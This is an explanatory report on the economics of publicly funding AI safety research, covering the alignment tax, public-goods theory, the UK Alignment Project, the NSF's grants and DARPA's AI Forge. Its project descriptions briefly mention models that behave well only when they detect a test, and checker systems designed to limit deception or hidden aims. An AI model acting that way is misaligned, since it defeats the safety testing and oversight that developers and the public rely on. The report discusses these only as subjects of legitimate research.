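# Public Funding of AI Safety Research and the Costs It Can and Cannot Cover

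## The costs of AI safety and the case for paying some of them publicly

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to keep them from causing serious harm. The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, do much of this research themselves. Governments and charitable foundations fund additional work through grants to outside researchers or public institutes with their own staff. The usual economic argument for this public spending, which predates the AI industry, is that knowledge costs a great deal to produce and very little to share, so a company that pays for a discovery bears the whole expense while its rivals get part of the benefit.

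That reasoning applies much less to the cost of using a safety method than to the cost of finding one, and a developer who wants a safe system has to meet both. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much to spend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, but that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. A company can drop a voluntary precaution when it becomes too expensive, so it matters how much safety costs and who pays for each part.

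### The alignment tax and its four parts

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts in order to build a safe system instead of the cheapest one. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a similar definition. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two ways of dealing with the tax: getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or agreements among them, and making it smaller. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, markovial and Dakara argue that if aligning a system loses no performance, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. If aligning it destroys all performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual loss to fall somewhere between these extremes.

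Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the idea easier to measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written when ChatGPT was new. He separated the performance a model loses through alignment, the effort and money spent aligning it, and the time alignment adds before release. Decisions about public funding require splitting the second category, development, into work that needs to be done only once for everyone and work that every developer must repeat, which makes four kinds of cost.

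Research cost is the one-off cost of discovering and testing a method. It stays the same however many models later use the method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers had to work out only once that this was possible and how to do it.

Per-model cost is the cost of applying a known method to one model, and the developer pays it again for each new model. For RLHF, that means gathering human comparisons of outputs, training a second model to predict them, retraining the main model using those predictions and checking the result. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built this way, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3, the model it was based on, had cost to develop. He added that most of the work would have been the same for a model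 ten times larger or smaller.

Running cost grows with use. Suppose a developer has its model write two answers to every request and delivers only the better one: the computing bill for serving users doubles, this year and every year after. Leike suggested expressing any loss of performance in these terms, as the extra computation at the time of use that would win the lost performance back. Two answers per request is then a 100% tax. (For four answers on a tenth of requests he gives 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, since one of the four answers is needed in any case.)

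The cost of delay is what a developer loses while training or release waits for safety work. Leike reports that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3. By the time he wrote, the company could do the same work in about three months because it could reuse data and code. If customers are ready to pay for the new model, the developer loses revenue during each month of delay.

The first two costs are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A discovery is a one-off expense only while it keeps working, and Leike expected more capable models to eventually outgrow the existing techniques, especially on tasks too hard for people to judge. He considered two possibilities. Each generation of models may need its own round of alignment research, in which case a public funder is taking on a recurring commitment. Or one solution may work at any scale, in which case humanity pays once, and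 what matters is whether it can raise the money in time. Nobody knows which is right, though the answer greatly affects what a grant buys.

### Why a published method is a public good

*Funding a Revolution* (US National Research Council, 1999), a study of government support for computing research, defines a pure public good in the economist's sense as one where each person's use leaves as much for everyone else and keeping others out is costly. A published safety method meets both conditions. A hundred developers can apply the same training procedure without using it up, and once the paper is online, its inventor has no practical way to stop them. A method available only to members of a consortium is a club good, which also isn't used up but is closed to outsiders. The study adds that private parties can supply public goods and that governments need not produce them. It claims only that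 competitive markets supply them badly.

The original argument began in 1959, when Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, asked who would pay for basic research, which has no specific application in view. He thought its value to society was high because it had so many uses. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes him: "Successful basic research projects very often have practical value in many fields." But a company sells in only a few of those fields and earns nothing from the rest. Nelson therefore expected basic research mainly from companies with a broad technological base, which could use almost any result somewhere. His example was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules with no practical aim, and his work led to nylon.

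Kenneth Arrow (1962) made the general form of this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why a market would produce too little of it.

- Research is risky. A company cannot insure itself against failure without weakening its own motive to succeed.
- An inventor can capture only part of the value. If tests show that some metal withstands high heat, everyone who later uses the metal for that purpose uses the finding, and so does the next inventor who goes on to test related metals. No patent system could charge them all.
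- The use of information does not depend on the scale of production. A method costs the same to find whether its owner applies it to one unit of output or to a million.

Selling the information does not solve these problems, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Arrow also saw that no price can both encourage discoveries and lead to the best use of them. Once a discovery exists, it is best to give it to everyone for the cost of transmission, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to make it. He concluded that the best allocation of resources to research would require funding from government or another nonprofit body, and that underinvestment would be worst in basic research.

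Suppose *n* developers would each gain *v* from a safety method that costs *F* to find. If whoever finds the method cannot keep it from the others, a developer acting alone will pay only when *v* is greater than *F*, and even then it may prefer to wait for a rival to go first. Together, the developers gain whenever *nv* is greater than *F*. So when the cost lies between *v* and *nv*, all of them would be better off with the method, but none of them pays for it. The benefit that goes to developers who did not pay is called the spillover. *Reasons for public support of research and development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) states the remedy: when research has a higher return for society than for the company doing it, society gains by lowering the company's cost.

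If the finder can keep the method secret, the motive to search returns, but every rival who wants the method has to spend *F* again, and the industry may spend *nF* on something that needed finding once. Arrow also objected that companies that hide results from one another cannot build on everything already known, as each step in research should. Secrecy is hard to keep up, too, because merely knowing that a thing can be done is, as the National Research Council observed, an important step towards working out how.

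An industry can do too little work on methods that leak to competitors while repeating work on methods that don't. Not all repetition is wasteful, though. Arrow thought it important to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence came in. He wanted many different attempts whose results everyone could see, not several companies making the same discovery in secret.

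The most relevant estimate of the size of this gap comes from outside AI. Akcigit and colleagues fitted a model of the economy to 13,708 yearly observations of French companies' research spending between 2000 and 2006. They estimated that companies fail to take account of 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others, and put the welfare loss at 4.6 percentage points, measured as consumption. They also found that companies were doing too much applied research, which a tax credit for all research alike would make worse. The best policy in their model subsidised basic research at 49% and applied research at 11%. These figures concern spillovers between industries in one country, so they cannot be applied to a handful of AI developers competing in a single market. Treating all research alike is still a risk in AI, because a subsidy for "AI safety" in general could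 easily go to work that companies would have done for their own reasons.

In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) himself called it at best incomplete to explain public research purely as a response to market failure, since that explains why companies do the job badly but not why universities should do it well. He stood by one positive reason from his old paper, that universities and public laboratories are much more used to making their findings fully public, but admitted he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic science. A safety grant therefore produces a public good only if the result is released in a form that others are free to use, and the terms of the grant have to secure that.

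### The argument applied to AI safety research

The fullest application to AI is in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout mainly asks whether insurers could make AI companies more careful, but he also considers why the companies might do too little safety research without insurers. One concern is that the research consists mostly of ideas and algorithms, which spill over to competitors more often than other kinds of asset. Another is that its cost comes up front and is more or less fixed, regardless of later sales.

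The second feature makes competition a problem. When several companies divide a market, each sells less and has less output over which to spread a fixed safety expense, so the return falls and the company invests less. Arrow showed that an inventor has more to gain from a competitive industry than a monopolist has from its own invention. In the simplest case, an invention that lowers the cost of each unit from *c* to *c′* is worth *c − c′* times the entire output of the competitive industry, while a monopolist saves on a smaller quantity because it produces less than a competitive industry would. The two results are compatible because Arrow deliberately set the problem of leaks aside and let his inventor collect a royalty from every user. A developer that publishes a safety method collects no royalty and can recover the expense only through its own sales.

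Trout does not think the argument for public funding covers all safety work, because companies have commercial reasons to do some of it themselves. They have refined RLHF extensively at their own expense. They also have good reason to work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact, since the company that solved it would win customers. Sometimes the alignment tax is negative, and companies need no subsidy because people prefer the aligned product. Leike reported that human evaluators on average clearly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

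Other precautions are harder to sell. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which then saw wider adoption. Leike cited this as a sign of what a performance tax can do in a competitive market, though he acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. Preventing rare catastrophes brings an even weaker commercial return, because customers can hardly notice that a disaster did not happen. Trout expects safety research to be most undersupplied here, especially exploratory work that might replace today's techniques. He thinks there is plenty of such work to do because the fields are so young. By his account, research on how to use AI systems safely even when they cannot be trusted began with a 2024 paper, and serious work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks began with a 2020 paper.

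Trout's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He writes that one should "strongly suspect" an undersupply but has no measurement of it. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, but this measures opinion and doesn't show how much of any shortfall comes from spillovers and how much from competition for customers. In pollution control, the nearest parallel, one early study found that industries with fewer competitors spent more on control, but later work contradicted it. Trout acknowledges that the literature is too sparse for confidence.

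Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, although he states that it did not fund this research. He favours compulsory insurance against catastrophe, with a single specialised insurer or a developer-owned mutual doing safety research for all its policyholders. Whoever paid for a discovery would then also collect most of the savings. But he accepts that no insurer would pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its customers' present products, and he calls public grants "essential". This concession goes against his employer's interest, which is some reason to take it seriously.

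### An invented example with two developers

All the figures that follow are invented. A safety method costs $50 million to discover and $2 million to fit to each model, and it adds 3% to the computing bill for serving users. Developer A is large and its bill is $10 billion a year. Developer B's is $100 million. Each releases one model in the year. A developer that pays for everything therefore spends

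research cost + (per-model cost × number of models) + (3% × computing bill),

which for A is 50 + 2 + 300 and for B is 50 + 2 + 3, in millions of dollars.

| Cost in the year, $ million (invented) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering the method | 50 | 50 |
| Fitting it to one model | 2 | 2 |
| Running it | 300 | 3 |
| Total if the developer pays for everything | 352 | 55 |
| Total if public money pays for a published discovery | 302 | 5 |
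| Share of the cost that the subsidy removes | 14% | 91% |

The same $50 million subsidy helps B much more than A. Without it, the method would cost B more than half of what it spends on serving its users, and B would very likely not use it. The subsidy reduces that cost to 5%. For A, the subsidy is only a modest discount, because most of the cost is running cost, which no grant for discovery can cover. The dividing line between the two situations is a computing bill of about $1.7 billion a year, above which 3% of the bill is more than $50 million.

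Paying publicly also removes the duplication. If A and B each made the discovery in secret, they would spend $407 million between them, whereas one published discovery brings the total to $357 million, including the public share. But if A would have found the method and published it anyway, B would have had free access to it without any grant, and the public money would only have replaced A's own spending, which economists call crowding out. B's cost is also $5 million only if it has the staff and equipment to use a published method, known as its absorptive capacity.

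The subsidy's share of the cost also depends on how long a method lasts, because a developer discovers it once but runs it every year. If nothing else changes over five years, the subsidy covers about 3% of A's total cost and 67% of B's. If models outgrow the method each year, as Leike feared they eventually would, the percentages in the table apply every year, but the $50 million must be spent again each time.

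A would benefit from a cheaper method. Cutting the running cost from 3% of the computing bill to 2% would save A $100 million a year and B $1 million. But A has a commercial reason to pay for that research itself, since it would get nearly all the benefit. This weakens the case for public money, though A would have no obligation to share the method with B.

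## The Alignment Project, the UK's open call for alignment research

The Alignment Project funds outside researchers in any country to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Other governments, charities and companies contribute money. The grants cover the cost of research but not the cost of using the resulting methods, which falls on whoever adopts them.

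### From £15 million to £27 million

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025. The UK government put its size at over £15 million in that day's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and investment from private venture capital funds for companies hoping to sell alignment products. Its founding backers were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, two British public research funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), AWS, and the AI developer Anthropic.

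The £15 million was a lot of money for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million a year that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, was putting into technical alignment research.

On 20 February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) named the first 60 recipients and raised the total funding to £27 million. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the extra £12 million. AISI did not say how much the other five gave.

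### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks to submit an outline of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the five criteria that reviewers used. The work had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", meaning it would have clear outputs and some route to use, and the team had to look capable of doing it.

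The AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. It then assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor from its own staff, who helped them improve the plan and the budget over a few weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's answers to applicants, explains that sponsors had no vote on the final panel, to avoid "advocacy bias".

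At most 7.5% of applicants got a grant, but nearly 60% of those on the shortlist did. The winners came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, far fewer than the applicants did. The number of applications shows that many researchers would do alignment work if someone paid for it. It is weaker evidence that a lack of money was holding back good work, since AISI has not published how many of the 700 or so proposals it rejected at the first stage were worth funding.

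Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average grant of £450,000, which is best treated as an upper limit. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) described the £27 million as "total funding available for alignment research", and ministers used similar words. By August 2026 the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, instead referred to over £27 million "awarded to over 60 projects". If AISI held back some of the money in February for a later round, the first 60 projects shared less than the full amount. The total may also include computing credits. If it included all £5 million of the AWS credits offered at the launch, the cash would come to £22 million, or about £367,000 a project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the average is a poor guide to the size of any one grant.

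### What the researchers are working on

Most of the funded projects are still some way from producing a method that developers could use. AISI highlighted three to show the range of fields, which includes computer science, economics and the physics-like study of how training behaves.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that a model can separate fact from opinion and pick up fewer bad habits from human writing. Another part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which lets people follow the exchange, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

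A developer could probably use these parts separately. Tracing and rating its own training data would be a per-model cost, though much of the work would carry over from one model to the next. Placing a checker beside an existing model would add a running cost, because a second system would have to examine whatever the first one proposed. The grant pays only to find out whether the design works. (Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage of review.)

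At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts a model's internal values during training). Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Energy Conserving Descent follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could work out in advance how likely each kind of outcome is. The team hopes to use this to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

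If this succeeds, a developer could copy the new optimiser into its own training code at little cost. Before trusting it with a very large training run, though, the developer would have to repeat the trials at its own scale, and a grant of £1 million or less cannot buy tests of that size. The project might also save developers money. Part of it examines whether a change to a model's attention blocks, the components that relate one part of a text to another, makes training converge faster. An optimiser that was both safer and faster would have a negative alignment tax, giving developers a commercial reason to adopt it.

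The third example comes from economics. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism and information design, the study of how rules, incentives and access to information shape what people do. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time and the trade-offs that result. They are also studying memory, because a designer can make an AI system forget something, which is not possible with a human employee.

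A useful result here would be a set of principles for deciding what a deployed system should remember about its user. A developer could apply them while designing a product, with little or no extra computing, but would still bear the loss if customers found a more forgetful assistant less helpful. Theory of this kind is easy to share because a rival needs only the paper and someone able to follow it.

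Other awards are closer to costs developers already pay. Stanford MS&E's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by the statistician John Duchi on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. If they need less data than developers now collect, each developer could save money on every new model. In the same department, Benjamin Van Roy is writing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. This work is further from practical use. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) has a grant to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test makes safety testing unreliable for every developer.

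### What a grant pays for

AISI covers all of a project's eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1 million. Its rules, in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, allow:

- the pay of everyone who works directly on the project, contractors included, along with employer taxes and pension contributions;
- materials and minor equipment, less any resale value at the end, provided that more than half of the equipment's use is for the project;
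- licences for software and data, and access to cloud computing;
- travel, accommodation and meals;
- overheads such as rent and administration, either at a flat 20% of labour costs or at a figure that the applicant works out and AISI reviews.

Recipients can also get cloud computing and API credits, which pay for sending requests to a company's models over the internet. AISI told applicants that it had a substantial computing budget with AWS and other providers and would consider dedicated hardware if security required it.

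AISI will not pay for staff training, lobbying, setting up a new organisation, contingency funds, gifts, fines or equipment meant for long-term use. It will not pay patent costs for universities that already receive public money for them. PhD students can draw a salary from a grant while they work on the project, but AISI does not intend the grant to cover a whole four-year doctorate.

The general rule at the end of the list, which matters most to a developer, excludes any activity unrelated to the project's aims. A team can test its method on models as part of the research, but it cannot use the grant to adapt the finished method to a company's product, run it there, or maintain the code after the project ends.

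AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily cover a month of salaries while it waits to be paid, but this is harder for small non-profits, which include some of the most specialised groups in alignment research.

The guidance on project length is inconsistent. In its answers to applicants on launch day, the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended projects of 4 to 6 months and promised to consider longer ones case by case. Two weeks later, it limited that advice to projects that AISI itself funded and recommended 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. But the cost guidance still gave "4 to 6 months only" as the reason for excluding long-term equipment. One applicant objected that starting within two weeks of the decision left no time to hire anyone. AISI replied that teams could include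 recruitment in their timetables.

The short limit did not hold for the award to the ELLIS Institute. Five researchers will work full time on test awareness for two years, funded by the department that AISI belongs to. If the grant stayed within £1 million, it would come to at most £100,000 per researcher per year, including computing. This one award does not show how long most of the 60 projects will last.

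### Who owns the results

Whether other developers can freely use the results depends on the terms of the grant. AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than on making the models themselves safer. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. Under the rules in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, recipients owned the intellectual property, but they had to make every reasonable effort to pass their findings on to the public, and to release any software under an open-source licence. Only a written agreement with UK Research and Innovation could change these terms.

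The published terms of the Alignment Project are looser. The recipient again owns whatever it develops, but grants the Project a worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use the intellectual property and sub-license it to others. AISI's guidance for applicants does not require recipients to publish and has no rule on open-source software. The binding terms are in a funding agreement between the funders and the recipient's institution, so an individual agreement could be stricter than the guidance. AISI describes the agreement as typically not negotiable.

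When several applicants asked about publication, the AI Security Institute (AISI) answered that restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check before releasing results. Asked how the programme would make its outputs accessible to the public, AISI pointed to the "actionable" criterion and named no specific measures. Under that criterion, applicants explain how they will disseminate their findings, share them with key stakeholders "and/or" apply them in practice, so a plan to share results with only a few organisations could pass.

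The sub-licence lets the Project open up a result that its owner wanted to keep closed, but the Project is not obliged to do so. It is also unclear who would decide. The Project is a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and AISI says the licence goes to the Project as a whole without explaining which members may rely on it. If only the members used it, the research result would be a club good.

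This may matter less for the university projects than it seems to, because academics have their own reasons to publish, whatever the grant requires. Ownership terms matter more for code and data, which a researcher can leave unreleased while still publishing the paper. Without the code, a developer may have to rebuild the method from its description, which is effectively a second research cost.

The AI Security Institute told for-profit applicants to expect additional terms set by the individual funders. British subsidy law also limits the public grants they can receive. An organisation that sells goods or services in a market may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in such grants over three financial years. The institute gives a research body that sells AI models as one example of an organisation this rule might cover. A commercial developer therefore could not rely on the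 scheme for repeated large grants.

Companies usually raise venture capital, in which an investor provides money in exchange for a share of the business. AISI warned that projects funded this way might have "additional considerations around commercial or sensitive information" when publishing. As Arrow's argument implies, an investor earns no return on a method that the company gives away. Developers might still gain from a product they could buy, since the seller would spread the research cost over many customers and have a reason to maintain the software, but each developer would pay part of that cost in the price.

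| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project grants | Alignment Project venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more | Depends on the investor |
| Owner of the results | Recipient | Recipient | The company, in which the investor holds a share |
| Publication | Every reasonable effort to inform the public | Case by case | Case by case, with commercial limits possible |
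| Software | Open-source licence | No rule in the public guidance | No rule in the public guidance |

AISI's older, smaller scheme thus had the stronger guarantee of free access. AISI has not explained why, but a plausible reason is that the Alignment Project's funders, some of them investors, have different interests and would have found it hard to agree on a single open-source rule.

### What the companies' money buys

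OpenAI is the only company whose cash contribution is public. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced the company's commitment of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million at the time), which is about a fifth of the £27 million. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. OpenAI stated that its money does not create a new programme or influence how AISI selects projects. It pays for more of the proposals that AISI's reviewers had already vetted. At £450,000 a project, £5.6 million would fund about 12 projects.

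The general rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, which gave funders some room to influence the selection. OpenAI's account is still credible, because the company joined after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals. A company that joined at the start could have had more influence. AISI has not published who scored which proposals.

The company said it pays outsiders because it sees no advantage for developers in exploratory and theoretical work, though it considers them best placed to do research that needs access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing. It also wants research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. Trout expected companies to supply too little of this kind of work. The $7.5 million may have added to OpenAI's safety spending or replaced some of it.

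Google and Meta do not back the fund, but they can use whatever its grantees publish, just as OpenAI can. OpenAI's gift brings it a wider range of ideas than its own staff would produce, goodwill, and perhaps some benefit from the Project's licence if members can use it.

Amazon's offer was mostly in kind, as AWS credits that researchers can spend only on AWS. The credits probably cost Amazon less than their face value, which includes its profit margin. They still help academics, who otherwise struggle to pay for large experiments. The amounts given by Anthropic and Microsoft are not public.

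### After the first round

In February 2026 ministers announced a second round for the summer, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the likely date for reopening applications. By mid-August AISI had changed the notice on the programme's website, writing without explanation that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run "further academic grant programs".

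One missed round does not necessarily mean the programme is over, but it leaves a gap for researchers who had planned around the summer. The gap matters more if Leike is right that today's techniques will stop working as models become more capable, because one round of grants would then not be enough. Many rejected applicants could have reapplied, and AISI had encouraged them to revise their proposals for future rounds.

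AISI has one other general scheme, the Challenge Fund, which it opened in March 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in any country, on subjects including cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money, a sensible requirement but hard to check. The scheme's largest award is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

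AISI itself is well funded. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promises another £120 million, nearly two years' spending at its current rate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the sum was in the Budget.

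The Treasury said the £120 million was for testing new AI systems, AISI's research and developing technical standards. It did not mention grants to outside researchers. The same package contains a £25 million challenge fund, but it is for British companies and other innovators in AI and cyber security, under a programme to improve the country's cyber defences.

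## Two US programmes, from open science grants to a research forum

The United States government has funded AI safety research in two different ways. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, offered ordinary science grants and left the winners to publish their findings. In 2026 the NSF joined the defence research agency DARPA in AI Forge, which plans to share its results within a forum of universities, companies and government bodies. Both programmes pay only for research, so a developer still has to adapt a method to its models and run it. The programmes differ in who may use the results, a question the Alignment Project's terms left unsettled.

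### The NSF's grants

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals that gave the older programme its name, offered $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system is one with a machine learning component, so the call covered software for hospitals, courts and self-driving cars as well as general models that other products build on. The NSF expected to fund about nine projects a year. Small projects could get up to $800,000 over at most three years, and large ones up to $1.5 million over at most four. Universities and non-profit research bodies in the US could apply, but companies could not.

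Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, a quarter of the planned total, which the NSF would pass on to the projects. The foundation could use the NSF's review system, which universities already trusted, and the NSF could run a larger programme. To prevent conflicts of interest, the NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

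The NSF also refused to consider proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. For example, it would turn down a proposal for a better pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, because the detector would make the cars safer only by being more accurate. It would consider a proposal to make a car slow down when it recognises something unlike anything in its training, even if this added nothing to the car's score on a standard test.

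The agency's stated reason was that developers usually measure a system on a fixed set of test cases, and a high score there is weak evidence of how the system will perform in conditions nobody has met before. The rule also has an economic effect. Carmakers already pay for accuracy because it sells cars, so a grant for it would largely replace their own money. The NSF's rule is easier to apply than the Challenge Fund's requirement that the research would not happen without the grant, because a reviewer can judge from the research plan alone, without guessing what a company would have done.

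The rule is still a rough filter against crowding out, because it sorts projects by how they improve safety, not by whether a company would have paid for them. RLHF might well have passed, since it changes how a model behaves more than how much it knows, yet companies have refined it for years at their own expense. The rule does allow a method with a negative alignment tax, as long as safety is the aim and the better performance is a side effect.

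### What the first awards bought

NSF's first awards totalled $10.9 million across 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. Given the limits on project size, at least three must have been large projects. This matters for a developer because NSF required large projects to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, though a small-scale one was enough.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to design algorithms that detect inputs unlike those a system has learned from. Once the team has published such an algorithm, any developer can use it without paying for the discovery. But each developer must still pay the per-model cost of deciding what counts as unusual for its own model, and the running cost of screening inputs while the system is in use.

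A University of Virginia project called CRASH looks for failures in self-driving software before they happen on the road. The team planned a framework that would test existing software in rare but realistic situations, find those in which it fails, and improve it so that the same failure doesn't recur. The framework needs to be invented only once, but each company would still have to run it on every new version of its software and fix any failures it found.

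CRASH also shows the gap in the NSF's rule. Carmakers have strong reasons to look for rare crashes, because crashes drive away customers and lead to compensation claims, and some companies would surely do this work without a grant. The public grant is easier to defend as a way to keep several companies from building the same framework in secret. Whether CRASH saves them that expense depends on how well a university's framework works on commercial software.

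Only two of the 11 summaries are clearly about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A Harvard team proposed mathematically rigorous ways of deploying such systems, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign proposed algorithms to verify the safety of AI that generates sequences. Most of the others deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or learning methods for autonomous machines. A company that trains large language models can read all of this research for free, but would have to do much of the work of adapting it to those models itself.

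The NSF's criteria for proposals led to another cost. Applicants had to define safety precisely and list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold. Such a guarantee is more useful than a vague claim, but a developer relying on it must show that its own product meets the assumptions, and check again when the product or its users change. The NSF would count the programme a success if developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments, but it gave them no money to do this.

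The programme awarded at least $10.9 million. That figure is slightly more than the $10 million the NSF had planned for one year. The call provided another $10 million for a second year, with proposals due in January 2024. The NSF has since archived the call.

The NSF relied mostly on existing university practices to get results shared. It required all applicants to submit a data management plan and referred them to its general guidance on disseminating results. Academics build careers on publications, so a method from one of these projects is likely to appear in a paper that a company in any country can read. It is less certain that code will be released, as was the case with the Alignment Project.

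### AI Forge and its eight companies

DARPA launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026. The White House had called for such a programme in its AI policy plan the previous year, to be led by DARPA in partnership with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), lists three research areas: AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks on AI systems, a subject the NSF had excluded from its own programme.

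A company called GovSignals runs the forum's online platform. By late November 2026 the forum's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed a fourth area, AI Assurance, and called CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new acronym also appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice that invites public comment on a draft from the centre.

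Eight frontier developers helped choose the research problems for the universities. In January 2026 they met the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies at a workshop, where the participants agreed on a list. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants released with the announcement, lists the first 15 problems and says the list will be revised every six months. It also says university teams will get access to computing and models on the scale that frontier developers use.

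The launch announcement does not name the eight companies, and it is unclear how many have committed to anything beyond the workshop. In June, DARPA still referred to the companies' "future participation" in the forum. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* counted 129 participating institutions and listed universities and government sponsors, but no companies.

DARPA planned university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", each lasting up to a year, and expected to make several awards annually. It capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but not cloud computing. A large NSF project would have had at most $375,000 a year over its full four years. AI Forge can therefore fund about four times as much work in a year, and its teams can test on bigger models. However, one year is short for a doctoral student's research or for retrying an idea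 that fails at first.

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum. It publishes each call, collects the proposals and sends them to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. A year later, each team demonstrates its results to the council. GovSignals does not list the council's members, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies vote on which projects get money.

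| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems | Researchers, within the NSF's rules | Government agencies and eight frontier developers |
| Applicants | US universities and non-profit research bodies, any number of proposals | US universities and military academies, one proposal each per round |
| Largest project | $1.5 million over up to four years | $1.5 million over one year in the first round, with $3 million or more planned |
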